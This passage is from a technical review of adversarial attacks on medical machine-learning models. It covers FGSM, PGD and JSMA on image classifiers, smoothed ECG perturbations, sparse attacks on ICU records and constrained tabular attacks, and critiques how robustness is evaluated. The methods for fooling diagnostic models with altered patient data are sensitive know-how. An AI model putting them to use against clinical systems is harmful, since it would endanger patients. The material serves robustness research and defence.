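| ResNet-50 | PGD examples | 60.2% | 82.7% | 66.2% | 27.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | Ordinary | 89.6% | 47.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | PGD examples | 70.2% | 85.6% | 64.7% | 47.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | Ordinary | 85.2% | 55.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | PGD examples | 70.2% | 66.4% | 19.9% | 0.2% |
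| EfficientNet-B2 | Ordinary | 88.0% | 56.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | PGD examples | 46.5% | 80.8% | 46.1% | 7.4% |
| ConvNeXt | Ordinary | 87.7% | 61.7% | 15.2% | 12.7% |
| ConvNeXt | PGD examples | 82.3% | 81.2% | 78.6% | 73.8% |

A hospital that tested the adversarially trained models only with FGSM would have chosen DenseNet-121 and ranked ConvNeXt third. Under the two-part suite, ConvNeXt led by almost 27 points. EfficientNet-B2 fell from 80.8% under FGSM to 7.4% under the suite. Plain PGD was also too weak a test, particularly for ResNet-50, which kept 66.2% under PGD but only 27.9% under the suite.

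Three of the trained networks scored higher under FGSM than on clean images, and ResNet-50 also did so under PGD. Their results on clean images were poor. EfficientNet-B2 would have been more accurate if it had called every lesion benign, since benign lesions made up about 55% of the dataset. Its AUC was 0.39 and ResNet-50's was 0.45, both worse than guessing.

The paper attributes ConvNeXt's success to its design, which borrows ideas from transformers, a newer family of networks. Batch normalisation is another possible explanation. The other four networks use it and ConvNeXt does not, so training on attacked images may have made them worse at handling clean ones. The paper's results come from one training run per model on a single dataset, and they cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

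### What an FGSM-only test can certify

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tested whether AI agents could audit clinical models without human help. Each agent received a trained model, patient data and written instructions, and had to program four tests. The tests covered FGSM attacks, attempts to infer which patients were in the training data, the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, and the distance to the decision boundary.

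Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs with full marks, costing about $12 and $8 in total, respectively. GPT-4o succeeded in 11 of 18. In five of its failed runs it stopped before writing the report, in another it submitted an empty file, and in the last it combined correct results into the wrong total. The two successful agents followed the specification reliably, but the value of the audit still depends on the tests it specifies.

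Its FGSM test shows the problem. The audit used breast cancer data and intensive care records to test three kinds of model: logistic regression, random forest, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Eniolade trained the XGBoost models on FGSM examples to harden them. A decision tree's output changes only in jumps, so its slopes are zero almost everywhere, as in the rounding example. The agents therefore had to take their gradients from a surrogate, a logistic regression trained on 30% of the training data.

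The table gives an FGSM score and a boundary score. The FGSM score is 1 minus the drop in AUROC on 100 test patients. The boundary score measures how many small steps towards a patient of the opposite class it takes to change the prediction.

| Model | Breast cancer, FGSM | Breast cancer, boundary | Intensive care, FGSM | Intensive care, boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.004 | 0.974 | 0.767 | 0.232 |
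| Random forest | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.324 | 0.416 |
| XGBoost, hardened | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.440 |

The scale also overstates robustness. The random forest scored 0.521 on breast cancer, about half the maximum, even though its AUROC fell from above 0.99 to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

Eniolade acknowledges that the perfect XGBoost scores could mean either that the hardening worked or that the surrogate's gradients matched XGBoost so poorly that the attack amounted to noise. The boundary test on the intensive care data, which uses no gradients, gives some reason to suspect the second. Hardened XGBoost scored only slightly above the random forest on that test, although its FGSM score was three times as high. This is weak evidence, because the test measures distance in only one direction. The audit did not test PGD, which would also have needed a surrogate. A black-box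 attack on XGBoost itself would be more informative.

For a linear model with known weights, FGSM finds the most harmful change within an L∞ budget, apart from clipping, so passing the test is evidence of robustness at that budget. For other models, an FGSM test can prove that a weakness exists but cannot rule one out, because a pass shows only that one particular change to each input failed. The model may still be vulnerable to attacks that use repeated steps, other norms or larger budgets.

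The FGSM score nevertheless makes up 35% of the audit's overall rating, which runs from 0 to 100. The hardened breast cancer model scored 90.41, above the threshold of 80 for a "production" verdict. It would have lost that verdict if a stronger attack had brought the FGSM component below about 0.70.

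## Heart recordings and the shape of a believable change

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A classifier receives it as a list of voltages in time order. A full hospital ECG has twelve channels, called leads, while a smartwatch or a small implanted monitor records one. At 300 readings per second, a one-minute recording from a single lead has 18,000 features.

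On a heart recording, each healthy heartbeat appears as a small bump (the P wave), then a tall, narrow peak (the QRS complex), then a broader bump (the T wave). The line is nearly flat between beats. Cardiologists read the shapes and the gaps between them. In atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm linked to strokes, the gaps vary and the P waves disappear.

### Why a tiny change can look wrong

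L∞, L2 and L0 all ignore the order of the readings, but a cardiologist looks at the shape of the line, which depends on that order. If an attacker raises every reading by 10 microvolts (µV), the whole line moves up slightly, as it does when an electrode shifts. If the attacker instead alternates between raising one reading by 10 µV and lowering the next by 10 µV, the change has the same size in all three norms, but the flat stretches between beats turn into a fine sawtooth with jumps of 20 µV.

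FGSM moves every reading by the full ε, so its change is a square wave that jumps by 2ε wherever the loss gradient changes sign. PGD can change some readings by less than ε, but many of the square edges remain. These jumps show in a heart recording because it is a thin line on a plain background, whereas the texture of a photograph can hide them.

### Smoothing the attack

Han, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, looked for changes without these edges. The details and figures here come from their 2019 preprint, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*.

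The study used 8,528 single-lead recordings from a public 2017 competition, each between 9 seconds and about a minute long. Of these, 5,076 showed a normal rhythm, 758 atrial fibrillation, 2,415 another rhythm and 279 only noise. The classifier was a 13-layer convolutional network that had won the competition. After training on 90% of the recordings, it classified 88% of the rest correctly.

The baseline was white-box PGD with 20 steps of size 1 and ε = 10, starting from the original recording. The preprint gives no unit, but *SCAR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) gives Han's limit as 10 µV, which is a tenth of a millimetre on standard ECG paper.

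To remove the square edges, the researchers added a second stage. The attacker no longer adjusts the recording directly but adjusts a hidden list of changes, θ, and adds a smoothed copy of it to the recording:

x′ = x + (1/5) × (θ ∗ K₁ + … + θ ∗ K₅)

The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which here replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights in each K follow a bell curve. The narrowest K covers 5 readings and the widest covers 19, or about 63 milliseconds. If θ jumps from −10 to +10, the largest jump between neighbouring readings in the smoothed change is 3.3. A sawtooth that alternates between +10 and −10 shrinks to about 0.4.

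θ starts as the PGD result, and the attacker then runs another 40 steps of PGD on θ itself, clipping it to ±10. Smoothing a finished PGD change would be simpler, but it could remove the very jumps that fooled the network. With smoothing inside the loop, the slope for each entry of θ is a weighted average of the slopes of nearby readings. Slopes that alternate in sign cancel out, so the attack relies on changes that survive the smoothing.

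For recordings with atrial fibrillation, the attack's target diagnosis was "normal", an error that could leave a patient at risk of stroke untreated. For the other three classes, any wrong diagnosis counted as a success. The smoothed attack changed the diagnosis of 74% of the test recordings that the network had first classified correctly, which implies that the network's accuracy under attack was about 23%. The preprint doesn't report a success rate for plain PGD, so we can't tell how much smoothing reduced the attack's effectiveness.

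### What the clinicians noticed

Two clinicians, one of them a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, compared 250 smoothed recordings with their originals. On average, they judged that both recordings belonged to the same class in 246.5 of the pairs, so the changes that fooled the network would rarely have altered a doctor's diagnosis.

The clinicians then tried to tell which recording in each pair was real. They identified the altered one in 95% of 100 pairs made with plain PGD and in 62% of another 100 made with the smoothed attack. On the smoothed pairs, the specialist scored 65% and the other clinician 59%.

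Smoothing clearly made the attack harder to see, but the abstract of the published paper goes further and calls the smoothed recordings "invisible to human expert evaluation". The specialist probably did see something, because someone guessing would average 50 out of 100 and reach 65 less than 1% of the time. But the test was easier than ordinary practice, where a doctor sees one recording, has no original beside it and doesn't expect tampering.

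Han and colleagues also asked whether the successful changes were rare. They made 1,000 versions of one altered recording by adding random noise to the change and smoothing it again. The network misclassified all of them. It also misclassified recordings made by joining the left half of one version to the right half of another. Across the test set, noise of this kind could still produce adversarial examples for 87.6% of the successfully attacked recordings. The noise was mild, though, with a standard deviation of 5 before smoothing and about 1.5 after.

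The attack requires altering the digital recording before the network reads it. According to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), the researchers acknowledged that this would be difficult for a hacker in the real world. Injecting a signal through the sensor is even harder because other noise interferes with it. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) notes that earlier ECG attacks were software simulations, and proposes "adversarial beats" designed around the physical limits of such an attack.

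### Three networks instead of one

Networks trained on the same data tend to share weaknesses, so having three of them vote may not make them much harder to fool than one. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, tried to make the three rely on different features. Their first method, decorrelation, penalises a network during training if a linear formula can predict its internal features from those of the networks trained before it. Their second, Fourier partitioning, gives the first network the whole recording and the other two different frequency bands of it.

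They used the same competition data and network design as Han and colleagues, and ran both plain PGD and the smoothed attack for 20 steps of ε/10. To attack all three networks, they switched to the next network's gradient at each step. The table gives the accuracy of five of their ensembles.

| Ensemble | Clean | PGD, ε = 10 | Smoothed, ε = 10 | PGD, ε = 50 | Smoothed, ε = 50 | PGD, ε = 100 | Smoothed, ε = 100 |
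|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8% | 66.8% | 68.9% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Decorrelated | 84.4% | 68.2% | 68.5% | 15.1% | 12.1% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Decorrelated and partitioned | 85.6% | 59.0% | 67.1% | 5.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.4% | 78.6% | 79.5% | 53.3% | 59.2% | 9.6% | 17.2% |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 80.1% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 58.6% | 62.4% | 23.7% | 29.0% |

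At ε = 10, the ordinary ensemble's accuracy was only about two points higher under the smoothed attack than under plain PGD. At larger budgets, the smoothed attack sometimes did more damage than PGD. The same thing happened on a second dataset of twelve-lead recordings, where at the smallest budget the ordinary ensemble kept 33.0% accuracy under PGD and 29.1% under the smoothed attack. A smoothed change is an average of values between −ε and +ε, so it always lies within PGD's budget too. PGD should therefore do at least as much damage if it is working well, but it evidently missed some of the most harmful changes.

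Wiedeman and Wang contrast Han's 74% success rate with an error rate of 33.18% for their ordinary ensemble, and conclude that several networks are harder to fool than one. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 33.18% comes from plain PGD and includes recordings that the ensemble misclassified before any attack. Counted Han's way, the smoothed attack succeeded on about 18%, assuming that it corrected no errors. That widens the gap, but Wiedeman and Wang also used a weaker attack, dividing 20 steps among three networks, while Han and colleagues ran 60 against one.

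Adversarial training protected accuracy far better than decorrelation alone, but on the twelve-lead data it lowered clean accuracy from 80.3% to 58.4%. The published results for that ensemble are identical to two decimal places under PGD and the smoothed attack at all four budgets, which looks like a copying error.

Combining decorrelation and partitioning did little for accuracy, but it often made it possible to tell when the ensemble was wrong. Wiedeman and Wang treated strong disagreement among the three networks as uncertainty. They then calculated the share of predictions that were either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain, averaged over all possible thresholds. Under PGD at ε = 50, this score was 67.7% for the combined ensemble and 17.5% for the ordinary one. At ε = 10, where more of the altered recordings would escape notice, the ordinary ensemble scored slightly higher (66.4%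 against 63.5%). The attacks were also not designed to keep the networks in agreement, which an attacker with full access could do.

Han showed clinicians changes only at ε = 10. No clinicians reviewed the larger changes in this study, so its results don't establish whether a cardiologist would accept the recordings at ε = 50 and 100, where the networks' accuracy was near zero.

### Invisible or believable?

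The smoothness of a change to a line is a better guide than its L2 length to whether people will notice it. In *ECGadv* (2019), most people found changes that minimised a measure of roughness less noticeable than changes that minimised L2. Cardiologists also labelled 12 recordings and three altered versions of each, and they gave every altered version the same label as its original.

Jia and Liao argue that aiming for invisibility is a mistake. They write that ordinary attack noise looks like "jitter" to an expert and is easy to filter out. They allow changes of up to 100 µV on some leads and 200 µV on others, 10 to 20 times Han's limit, but keep them below 15 Hz and smooth them over about 50 milliseconds. *Tiny noise, big mistakes* uses a similar frequency limit on brain recordings, filtering the change to between 0.1 and 15 Hz in an attack on a device that lets people spell with brain activity.

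SCAR computes one change and adds it to every patient's recording. The change fooled the network it was made on 82.5% of the time and a ResNet 58.1% of the time. A rival method that applied the same filters only after computing its change fooled them 80.3% and 16.6% of the time. This suggests that smoothing should happen while the change is being computed, as in Han's method, although the rival also used a different attack algorithm. On a third network, the rival did slightly better than SCAR (34.8% against 31.0%).

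About 90% of SCAR's successes turned the diagnosis into a heart attack, because the change imitated a raised ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave. Jia and Liao say that cardiologists confirmed the changes were plausible, but they don't report the number of cardiologists or their scores. If the forged recording would convince a cardiologist too, a network that reports a heart attack has arguably read it correctly, and the recording may not be an adversarial example under the "error region" definition.

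### Why isolated changes leave spikes

JSMA would move a few readings to the end of their range and leave the rest unchanged. At 300 readings per second, one altered reading lasts 3.3 milliseconds, while a normal QRS complex lasts roughly 80 to 100 milliseconds. The altered reading would appear as a thin vertical line, much narrower than anything the heart produces. A pacemaker's pulse can look similar, but it comes at regular points in the heartbeat, while JSMA picks readings using the gradient of the model's output.

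On MNIST, JSMA altered about 4% of the pixels in a successful attack. The same share of a one-minute recording would be about 720 readings, or 12 spikes per second. Smaller steps would lower the spikes, but JSMA would probably need more of them. Smoothing with Han's method would turn a single spike into a bump 19 readings wide and about a sixth as high, so the change would no longer be sparse and might no longer fool the network. JSMA's standard pair search would also have to compare about 162 million pairs in the first round.

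Sparse attacks other than JSMA can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on recordings. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026) describes SAGA, which uses PGD to alter selected channels and moments in electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. SAGA lowered accuracy by 77% on average while changing 5% of the data. In *Perturbing BEAMs*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used both dense and sparse changes to maps of brain activity to mislead models that diagnose epilepsy.

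### FGSM and PGD on the same recordings

Only one recent ECG study, described below, seems to report FGSM and PGD side by side, and it also tests JSMA. The closest other comparison uses EEGs. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested EEGNet, a small network that predicts which of four movements a person is imagining, on recordings from nine people. Each recording had 22 channels with 250 readings per second.

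PGD took 20 steps of ε/4 from five random starts. It did at least as much damage as FGSM at all four budgets, but its lead grew only from 0.06 percentage points at ε = 0.001 to 0.93 at ε = 0.01. These budgets apply after standardisation, so they don't correspond to a fixed voltage. The attacks were strong enough to tell apart, since at ε = 0.005 PGD lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 22.8%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. In a pilot test, 10, 20 and 50 steps of PGD gave exactly the same accuracy. The most likely reason for PGD's small lead is that EEGNet is almost linear over such short distances.

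Rehman and Shafique also tested whether shrinking the network to fit a low-power device would protect it. Removing half the weights or rounding them to 8 bits barely changed EEGNet's accuracy under PGD.

Chowdhury and Hossain name FGSM and PGD as their attacks but report results only for FGSM, on EEGs converted into images. Their own network was 88.2% accurate on clean data but 99.9% to 100% accurate under FGSM at ε = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, apparently after training on attacked images. They acknowledge that these results look unusually strong and credit the image format and the averaging of several networks. Accuracy that rises under attack is also a sign of label leaking and gradient masking, which PGD results would have helped to rule out.

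## Health records and tables of clinical values

An electronic health record lists a patient's diagnoses, treatments, test results and personal details. A model usually receives it as one row of a table, or as a grid with a column for each hour or hospital visit. The pixels of an X-ray all measure the same thing, but the entries in a record have different units and meanings, and they must be consistent with one another.

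### What makes a record valid

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) sorts the rules that an altered row must obey into four types. The table adds a clinical example of each.

| Type of rule | What it requires | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Immutability | Some features never change | The patient's age |
| Boundaries | A value stays between a lower and an upper limit | Oxygen saturation can't exceed 100% |
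| Feature type | A value is continuous, a whole number or a category | A diagnosis code is either 0 or 1 |
| Relationships | Features agree with one another | The day's lowest heart rate can't exceed its highest |

Relationships are the hardest to respect, because changing one value may require changing others. Blood gases are an example. The acidity of blood (pH) depends on bicarbonate, in millimoles per litre, and on the pressure of carbon dioxide (PaCO₂), in millimetres of mercury:

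pH = 6.1 + log₁₀(bicarbonate / (0.03 × PaCO₂))

With bicarbonate at 24 and PaCO₂ at 40, the pH is 7.40. If an attacker raises PaCO₂ to 50 and leaves bicarbonate unchanged, the pH should fall to 7.30. A record that still lists a pH of 7.40 is inconsistent, although each of its three values is plausible on its own.

Other relationships, such as the links between diagnoses and treatments, are looser. Choi, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning the Graphical Structure of Electronic Health Records with Graph Convolutional Transformer* that models predict heart failure better when they can use these links. Health records often omit some of them, and insurance claims contain none, so an attacker would struggle to write down every rule that a believable record follows.

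Rows can also be very short. A medical image can have tens of thousands of features, while one of the clinical tables discussed below has 30, few enough for a doctor to read them all. FGSM relies on the combined effect of many small changes, so it may have to change each value in a short row by more.

### FGSM on a yes/no code

Suppose a model reads 1,000 diagnosis codes, each stored as 1 if the patient has the diagnosis and 0 if not, and the patient has 10 of them. With ε = 0.1, FGSM changes some of the zeros to 0.1 and some of the ones to 0.9. Clipping to the range 0 to 1 leaves the other codes unchanged. Real records don't contain fractional diagnosis codes, and if the hospital's software rounds every code to 0 or 1, that undoes the attack's changes.

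The changes survive rounding only if ε is above 0.5. Every code with a positive slope then becomes 1 and every code with a negative slope becomes 0, whatever the patient had before. If the slopes are evenly split between the two signs, the patient then has about 500 diagnoses. PGD with an L∞ budget has the same problem.

JSMA suits diagnosis codes better because it adds or removes whole diagnoses, and its limit on altered features has a clear meaning, such as "no more than three codes". Its search over pairs of features, which made it impractical on large images, is manageable here, since a row of 30 features has 435 pairs and a record of 1,000 codes has 499,500.

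JSMA's advantage doesn't extend to every kind of entry. A full-range step on a lab value produces an extreme result that a doctor may well notice. JSMA also doesn't enforce any of the relationship rules by itself, so it could add a pregnancy code to a man's record. The attacker can exclude age and other fixed features from the search, but this is just as easy with FGSM and PGD.

As with images, the slope can poorly predict the effect of a full-range change. If a code c adds 2c² to the score, its slope at c = 0 is zero, so JSMA does not select it, even though switching it on would raise the score by 2. Integrated gradients avoid this problem by averaging the slope over the path from 0 to 1, which here gives the correct value of 2.

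*Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019) tested this idea outside medicine, on networks that classify the nodes of a graph. The links between nodes, like diagnosis codes, are either present or absent. A version of JSMA with integrated gradients did more damage than either FGSM or ordinary JSMA. The improvement over ordinary JSMA can't have been large in absolute terms, because ordinary JSMA already left only 4% to 6% of the sampled nodes correctly classified.

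### Finding the fragile measurements in intensive care

In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) used an attack to find which measurements a hospital most needs to get right. If a small error in a patient's sodium reading could reverse a model's prediction, staff should take particular care over sodium.

They argued that such an attack should be sparse, because changing many entries at once could give the patient a new illness. For example, adding both hypertension and heart failure to a record would make it describe someone with heart disease, which the original patient never had.

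The data came from MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from the intensive care units of a Boston hospital. After preparation, the dataset had 37,559 records, 11.1% of them from patients who died in hospital. Each record was a grid of 19 measurements (6 vital signs and 13 lab tests) over 48 hours, or 912 entries, all rescaled to between 0 and 1.

The model was a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward. It predicted whether the patient would die in hospital, with an AUC of 0.91. It flagged 81% of the patients who died, but only 41% of the patients it flagged died.

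The attack is white-box and looks for an altered record X′ that minimises

max(z_current − z_wanted, −κ) + λ × ‖X′ − X‖₁

where the two z values are the logits of the model's current answer and of the opposite one. The constant κ, usually zero, sets how far the opposite answer has to lead. The last term is the L1 size of the change, and λ sets how much it counts.

In each round, the attacker takes a gradient step that moves the prediction toward the opposite answer, then shrinks the change to every entry by λ and cancels any change smaller than λ. The attack ends when the prediction flips or after a maximum number of rounds.

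The L1 term penalizes every unit of change equally, so the attack is sparse: it concentrates on the inputs where a change moves the model's output most. In the toy clinical model, the best L1 attack would lower only the first lab value, by just over 0.125, whereas JSMA lowered it to zero.

Different settings of λ give different successful attacks on the same patient. To choose among them, Sun and colleagues used the score

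D = √(M² + 2P²)

where M is the largest change to any entry and P is the share of entries changed. Lower is better. An attack that moves 27 entries by up to 0.15 scores 0.16. A change of 0.02 to all 912 entries scores 1.41, and moving a single entry from 0.5 to 0 scores 0.50. The measure therefore penalises both the dense changes of FGSM and the full-range changes of JSMA.

The researchers attacked only the records of patients whom the model had classified correctly. For more than half of those predicted to survive, they could change the prediction to death by altering about 3% of the entries (roughly 27), each by no more than 0.15. Changing a prediction from death to survival was harder.

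A change of 0.15 isn't negligible. Before rescaling, the researchers removed outliers, defined as values that fell outside the middle half of the data by more than 1.5 times the width of that half (the interquartile range). The remaining values span at most about four interquartile ranges, so 0.15 is up to 0.6 of an interquartile range. If the middle half of sodium readings ran from 136 to 142 millimoles per litre, the change could be as large as 3.6 millimoles per litre.

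They then gave each measurement a susceptibility score. For each of the 48 hours, they multiplied the largest change the attack made to that measurement in any patient by the share of patients in whom it changed the measurement, then added up the results. The table gives the five highest scores in each direction.

| Rank | Survival changed to death | Score | Death changed to survival | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
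| 1 | Sodium | 0.64 | Creatinine | 1.95 |
| 2 | PaCO₂ | 0.61 | Sodium | 1.48 |
| 3 | Bicarbonate | 0.57 | Lactate | 0.72 |
| 4 | Glucose | 0.51 | Bicarbonate | 0.56 |
| 5 | Creatinine | 0.46 | pH | 0.54 |

The ranking depends strongly on the direction of the error. Lactate came third when the attack changed death to survival but 16th out of 19 in the other direction. Temperature was near the bottom both times. The order at the top of the survival-to-death list is uncertain, because the scores for sodium, PaCO₂ and bicarbonate are close together and each varied by about 0.13. Each score also uses the largest change in any patient, so one unusual case can raise it.

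The attack mostly changed measurements from recent hours, which Sun and colleagues attribute to how an LSTM retains and discards information. Some measurements, including sodium and breathing rate, were more susceptible earlier in the stay. In their example patients, raising sodium several hours before the prediction pushed the model towards predicting survival, but raising it in the final hour could push the model towards predicting death. This may reflect a quirk of the network more than any effect of sodium itself.

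Sun and colleagues suggest that doctors could use the scores to decide how often to repeat expensive tests. This is risky because some of the "susceptible" entries were probably never measured. Hospitals don't run most lab tests hourly, so the researchers filled the gaps in their hourly grid with the patient's own average.

The attack also had no strict validity rules, so nothing kept PaCO₂, bicarbonate and pH, three of the 19 measurements, consistent with one another. An attack that had to preserve the blood-gas equation might have needed to change more entries or produced a different ranking. The study did not compare its attack with FGSM, PGD or JSMA, so it supports the case for sparse changes but does not show which of the three works best on such records.

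### Choosing a code and a visit

LAVA, introduced in *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019), is closer to JSMA. It attacks records that cover many visits, where most possible codes are absent at any one visit. The attacker has to choose which codes to change and at which visits.

*Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021), a survey, describes LAVA as an attack based on JSMA and attention, the part of some networks that sets how much weight each piece of the input receives. According to *SurvAttack* (2024), a paper about attacking a different kind of model, LAVA's combination of a saliency map and attention picks out the best feature to change at a specific visit. LAVA is designed to make as few changes as possible and to keep the likelihood of detection low.

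LAVA lowered the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) of models that use attention from 0.5 to 0.08. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and recall is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. The AUPR summarises precision at every level of recall. Random guessing gives an AUPR about equal to the share of patients with the condition, so an AUPR of 0.08 is no better than guessing if 8% of the patients have it, and worse if more do.

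This is strong evidence that a saliency-based attack can ruin predictions from coded records. But the AUPR can't be converted into a success rate, so the result isn't comparable with Sun's. *Susceptible Temporal Patterns Discovery for Electronic Health Records* describes a later attack that again used MIMIC-III and looked for fragile patterns over time.

### Making gradient attacks obey the rules

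Neither FGSM nor ordinary PGD checks relationships between features. Suppose a rescaled record gives a patient's lowest heart rate of the day as 0.60 and the highest as 0.65. If the loss gradient is positive for the lowest rate and negative for the highest, FGSM with ε = 0.05 changes the lowest to 0.65 and the highest to 0.60. Both values are within their limits, but the record is impossible because the lowest rate is now above the highest.

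One solution is to add the rules to the loss. Constrained PGD (CPGD), an earlier attack from Simonetto's group, gives each rule a penalty that is zero when the row obeys it and grows with the size of the violation. For the heart rates, the penalty is

max(0, lowest − highest)

which is 0.05 in the example. CPGD raises the model's loss minus all the penalties, so a step that breaks a rule has to gain enough loss to pay for it.

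CPGD rarely succeeded. Its steps shrink on a fixed schedule, and it can get stuck among invalid rows. Constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD) changes three things:

1. It adopts the adaptive step size and momentum of Auto-PGD.
2. It starts once from the original row and once from a random point.
3. After each step, it repairs equations between features. If a table includes the difference between two blood pressures, for example, the repair recalculates that difference.

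Simonetto and colleagues tested these attacks on four datasets, one of them clinical. The clinical dataset, WiDS, contains data on intensive care patients, including whether they survived, and has 30 linear rules. The attacks changed only the records of patients who died, to try to make the model predict survival. The changes were limited to an L2 length of 0.5.

The next table gives accuracy under attack on WiDS for five neural networks. LowProFool is a gradient attack that mainly changes less conspicuous features. MOEVA is an evolutionary attack that uses no gradients. It generates many altered rows, keeps the best and varies them again.

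| Network | No attack | LowProFool | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 75.5% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 48.0% | 59.2% |
| RLN | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.3% | 61.8% | 67.7% |
| VIME | 72.3% | 72.3% | 71.5% | 51.4% | 59.4% |
| STG | 77.6% | 77.6% | 77.5% | 65.1% | 68.8% |
| TabNet | 79.7% | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 13.9% |

The two older gradient attacks, CPGD and LowProFool, would have made these models look almost perfectly robust. Across all four datasets, CPGD succeeded on 132 rows and LowProFool on 3. CAPGD succeeded on all of those rows and found valid adversarial examples for another 6,597 on which both older attacks failed.

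These counts don't give the share of altered rows that were invalid, because Simonetto and colleagues count an invalid row as correctly classified. A failed attack may therefore mean that the row broke a rule or that it didn't fool the model. The gap between CPGD and CAPGD can't be due to the rules alone, since CPGD also takes them into account and CAPGD has better step sizes and starting points.

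Gradients become less useful as the number of rules grows. On a network traffic dataset with 360 rules, CAPGD did not fool any of the five models on a single row, while MOEVA reduced one model's accuracy to zero. The clinical dataset, WiDS, had only 30 rules, all linear. Real records also have nonlinear relationships, such as the blood-gas equation, so CAPGD's success on WiDS may overstate its ability to fool a model with altered records that a doctor would accept.

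Adversarial training with PGD examples gave uneven protection on WiDS. Against a combination of CAPGD and MOEVA, accuracy rose from 5.3% to 58.4% for TabNet but fell from 63.8% to 45.2% for STG. TabNet's gain is hard to interpret because the test counts only patients who died. A model that predicted death for nearly everyone would score well with or without an attack, and TabNet's accuracy without an attack also rose, from 79.7% to 98.4%.

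### Five attacks on eleven tables

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compared five untargeted white-box attacks: FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and DeepFool, which looks for the shortest L2 route across the decision boundary. It used random noise as a baseline. The target models were logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network), and two transformers designed for tables.

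Only one of the eleven datasets, BreastCancer, is clinical. It has 569 rows and 30 numerical features, which measure cell nuclei in tissue samples. The researchers attacked 114 of the rows, so each one accounts for almost a percentage point of accuracy. The models were 90% to 97% accurate before the attacks. The other datasets cover subjects such as income, electricity prices and wine.

FGSM, BIM and PGD had higher success rates than the two L2 attacks on the income data and on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending. Almost every attack did very well on the electricity data. Attacks generally needed larger budgets to reach the same success rate against the transformers as against the simpler models.

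The settings put PGD at a disadvantage to FGSM. PGD took ten steps of ε/10 from a random start, too few to reach the limit from every starting point. On logistic regression, a feature would on average end up only three quarters of the way from its original value to the limit, so PGD should do less damage than FGSM on this model.

The benchmark's success rate also includes errors that the model made before the attack. Logistic regression was 66.5% accurate on COMPAS, so an attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of 33.5%.

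He and colleagues also argue that success is not enough, because people can easily spot changes in a table. They measure how noticeable an attack is in four ways:

- Sparsity is the number of features changed.
- Proximity is the size of the change in a norm such as L2.
- Sensitivity divides each change by the feature's usual spread, so a change to a feature that barely varies counts for more.
- Deviation measures how unusual the change is, given how the features normally vary together.

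Deviation comes closest to measuring whether a change preserves the relationships between features. Suppose two lab values have the same spread and a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by one standard deviation gives a deviation of 1.03. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount gives 4.47, although the L2 length of the change is the same. The BreastCancer features include the radius, perimeter and area of the same nuclei, and FGSM could easily move these in inconsistent directions.

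A larger ε usually fools more models but also raises proximity, sensitivity and deviation, which can make the attack easier to notice. Sparsity hardly depends on ε, because FGSM changes every feature with a nonzero slope at any budget. On BreastCancer, that could be all 30 features. The benchmark doesn't include JSMA or any other attack designed to change few features, so it can't show whether a sparse attack would fool the same models less conspicuously.

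Unequal settings also affect clinical studies. *Sex-Stratified Machine Learning for the Prediction of Post-COVID Condition* tested models based on data from 1,006 patients, using FGSM with ε = 0.1 as a mild attack and PGD with ε = 0.3 as a strong one. Because PGD's budget was three times as large, the difference between the two results would reflect both the budget and the algorithm. PGD's 20 steps of 0.01 also add up to only 0.2, less than its budget of 0.3.

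Automatic checks may catch some altered records. Watson and Al Moubayed built a detector that uses explanations of a model's predictions, and reported 77% accuracy on MIMIC-III and a second set of health records. At that accuracy, the detector would miss many attacks or wrongly flag many genuine records.

### Attacks on records without gradients

The attacks described so far need the model's gradients or, in MOEVA's case, its scores. *MedAttacker* (2021), a black-box attack, also needs scores. It first chooses a position in the patient's history and then a substitute for the code there, using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. *SurvAttack* is a black-box attack on survival models, which predict the time until an event such as death. It uses a medical ontology, a structured catalogue of how medical concepts relate, to guide its changes.

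MedAttacker's success rates were modest. It succeeded on 8.98% of heart failure cases and 14.68% of dementia cases against Retain, a network that reads visits in sequence, and on less than 5% of either against SAnD, a transformer. Its success rate rose with the number of visits it could alter, reaching 31.33% in a test that allowed up to 40 visits per patient. *MedAttacker* therefore recommends that hospitals restrict who can see the records.

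## Studies that rank the saliency map attack first

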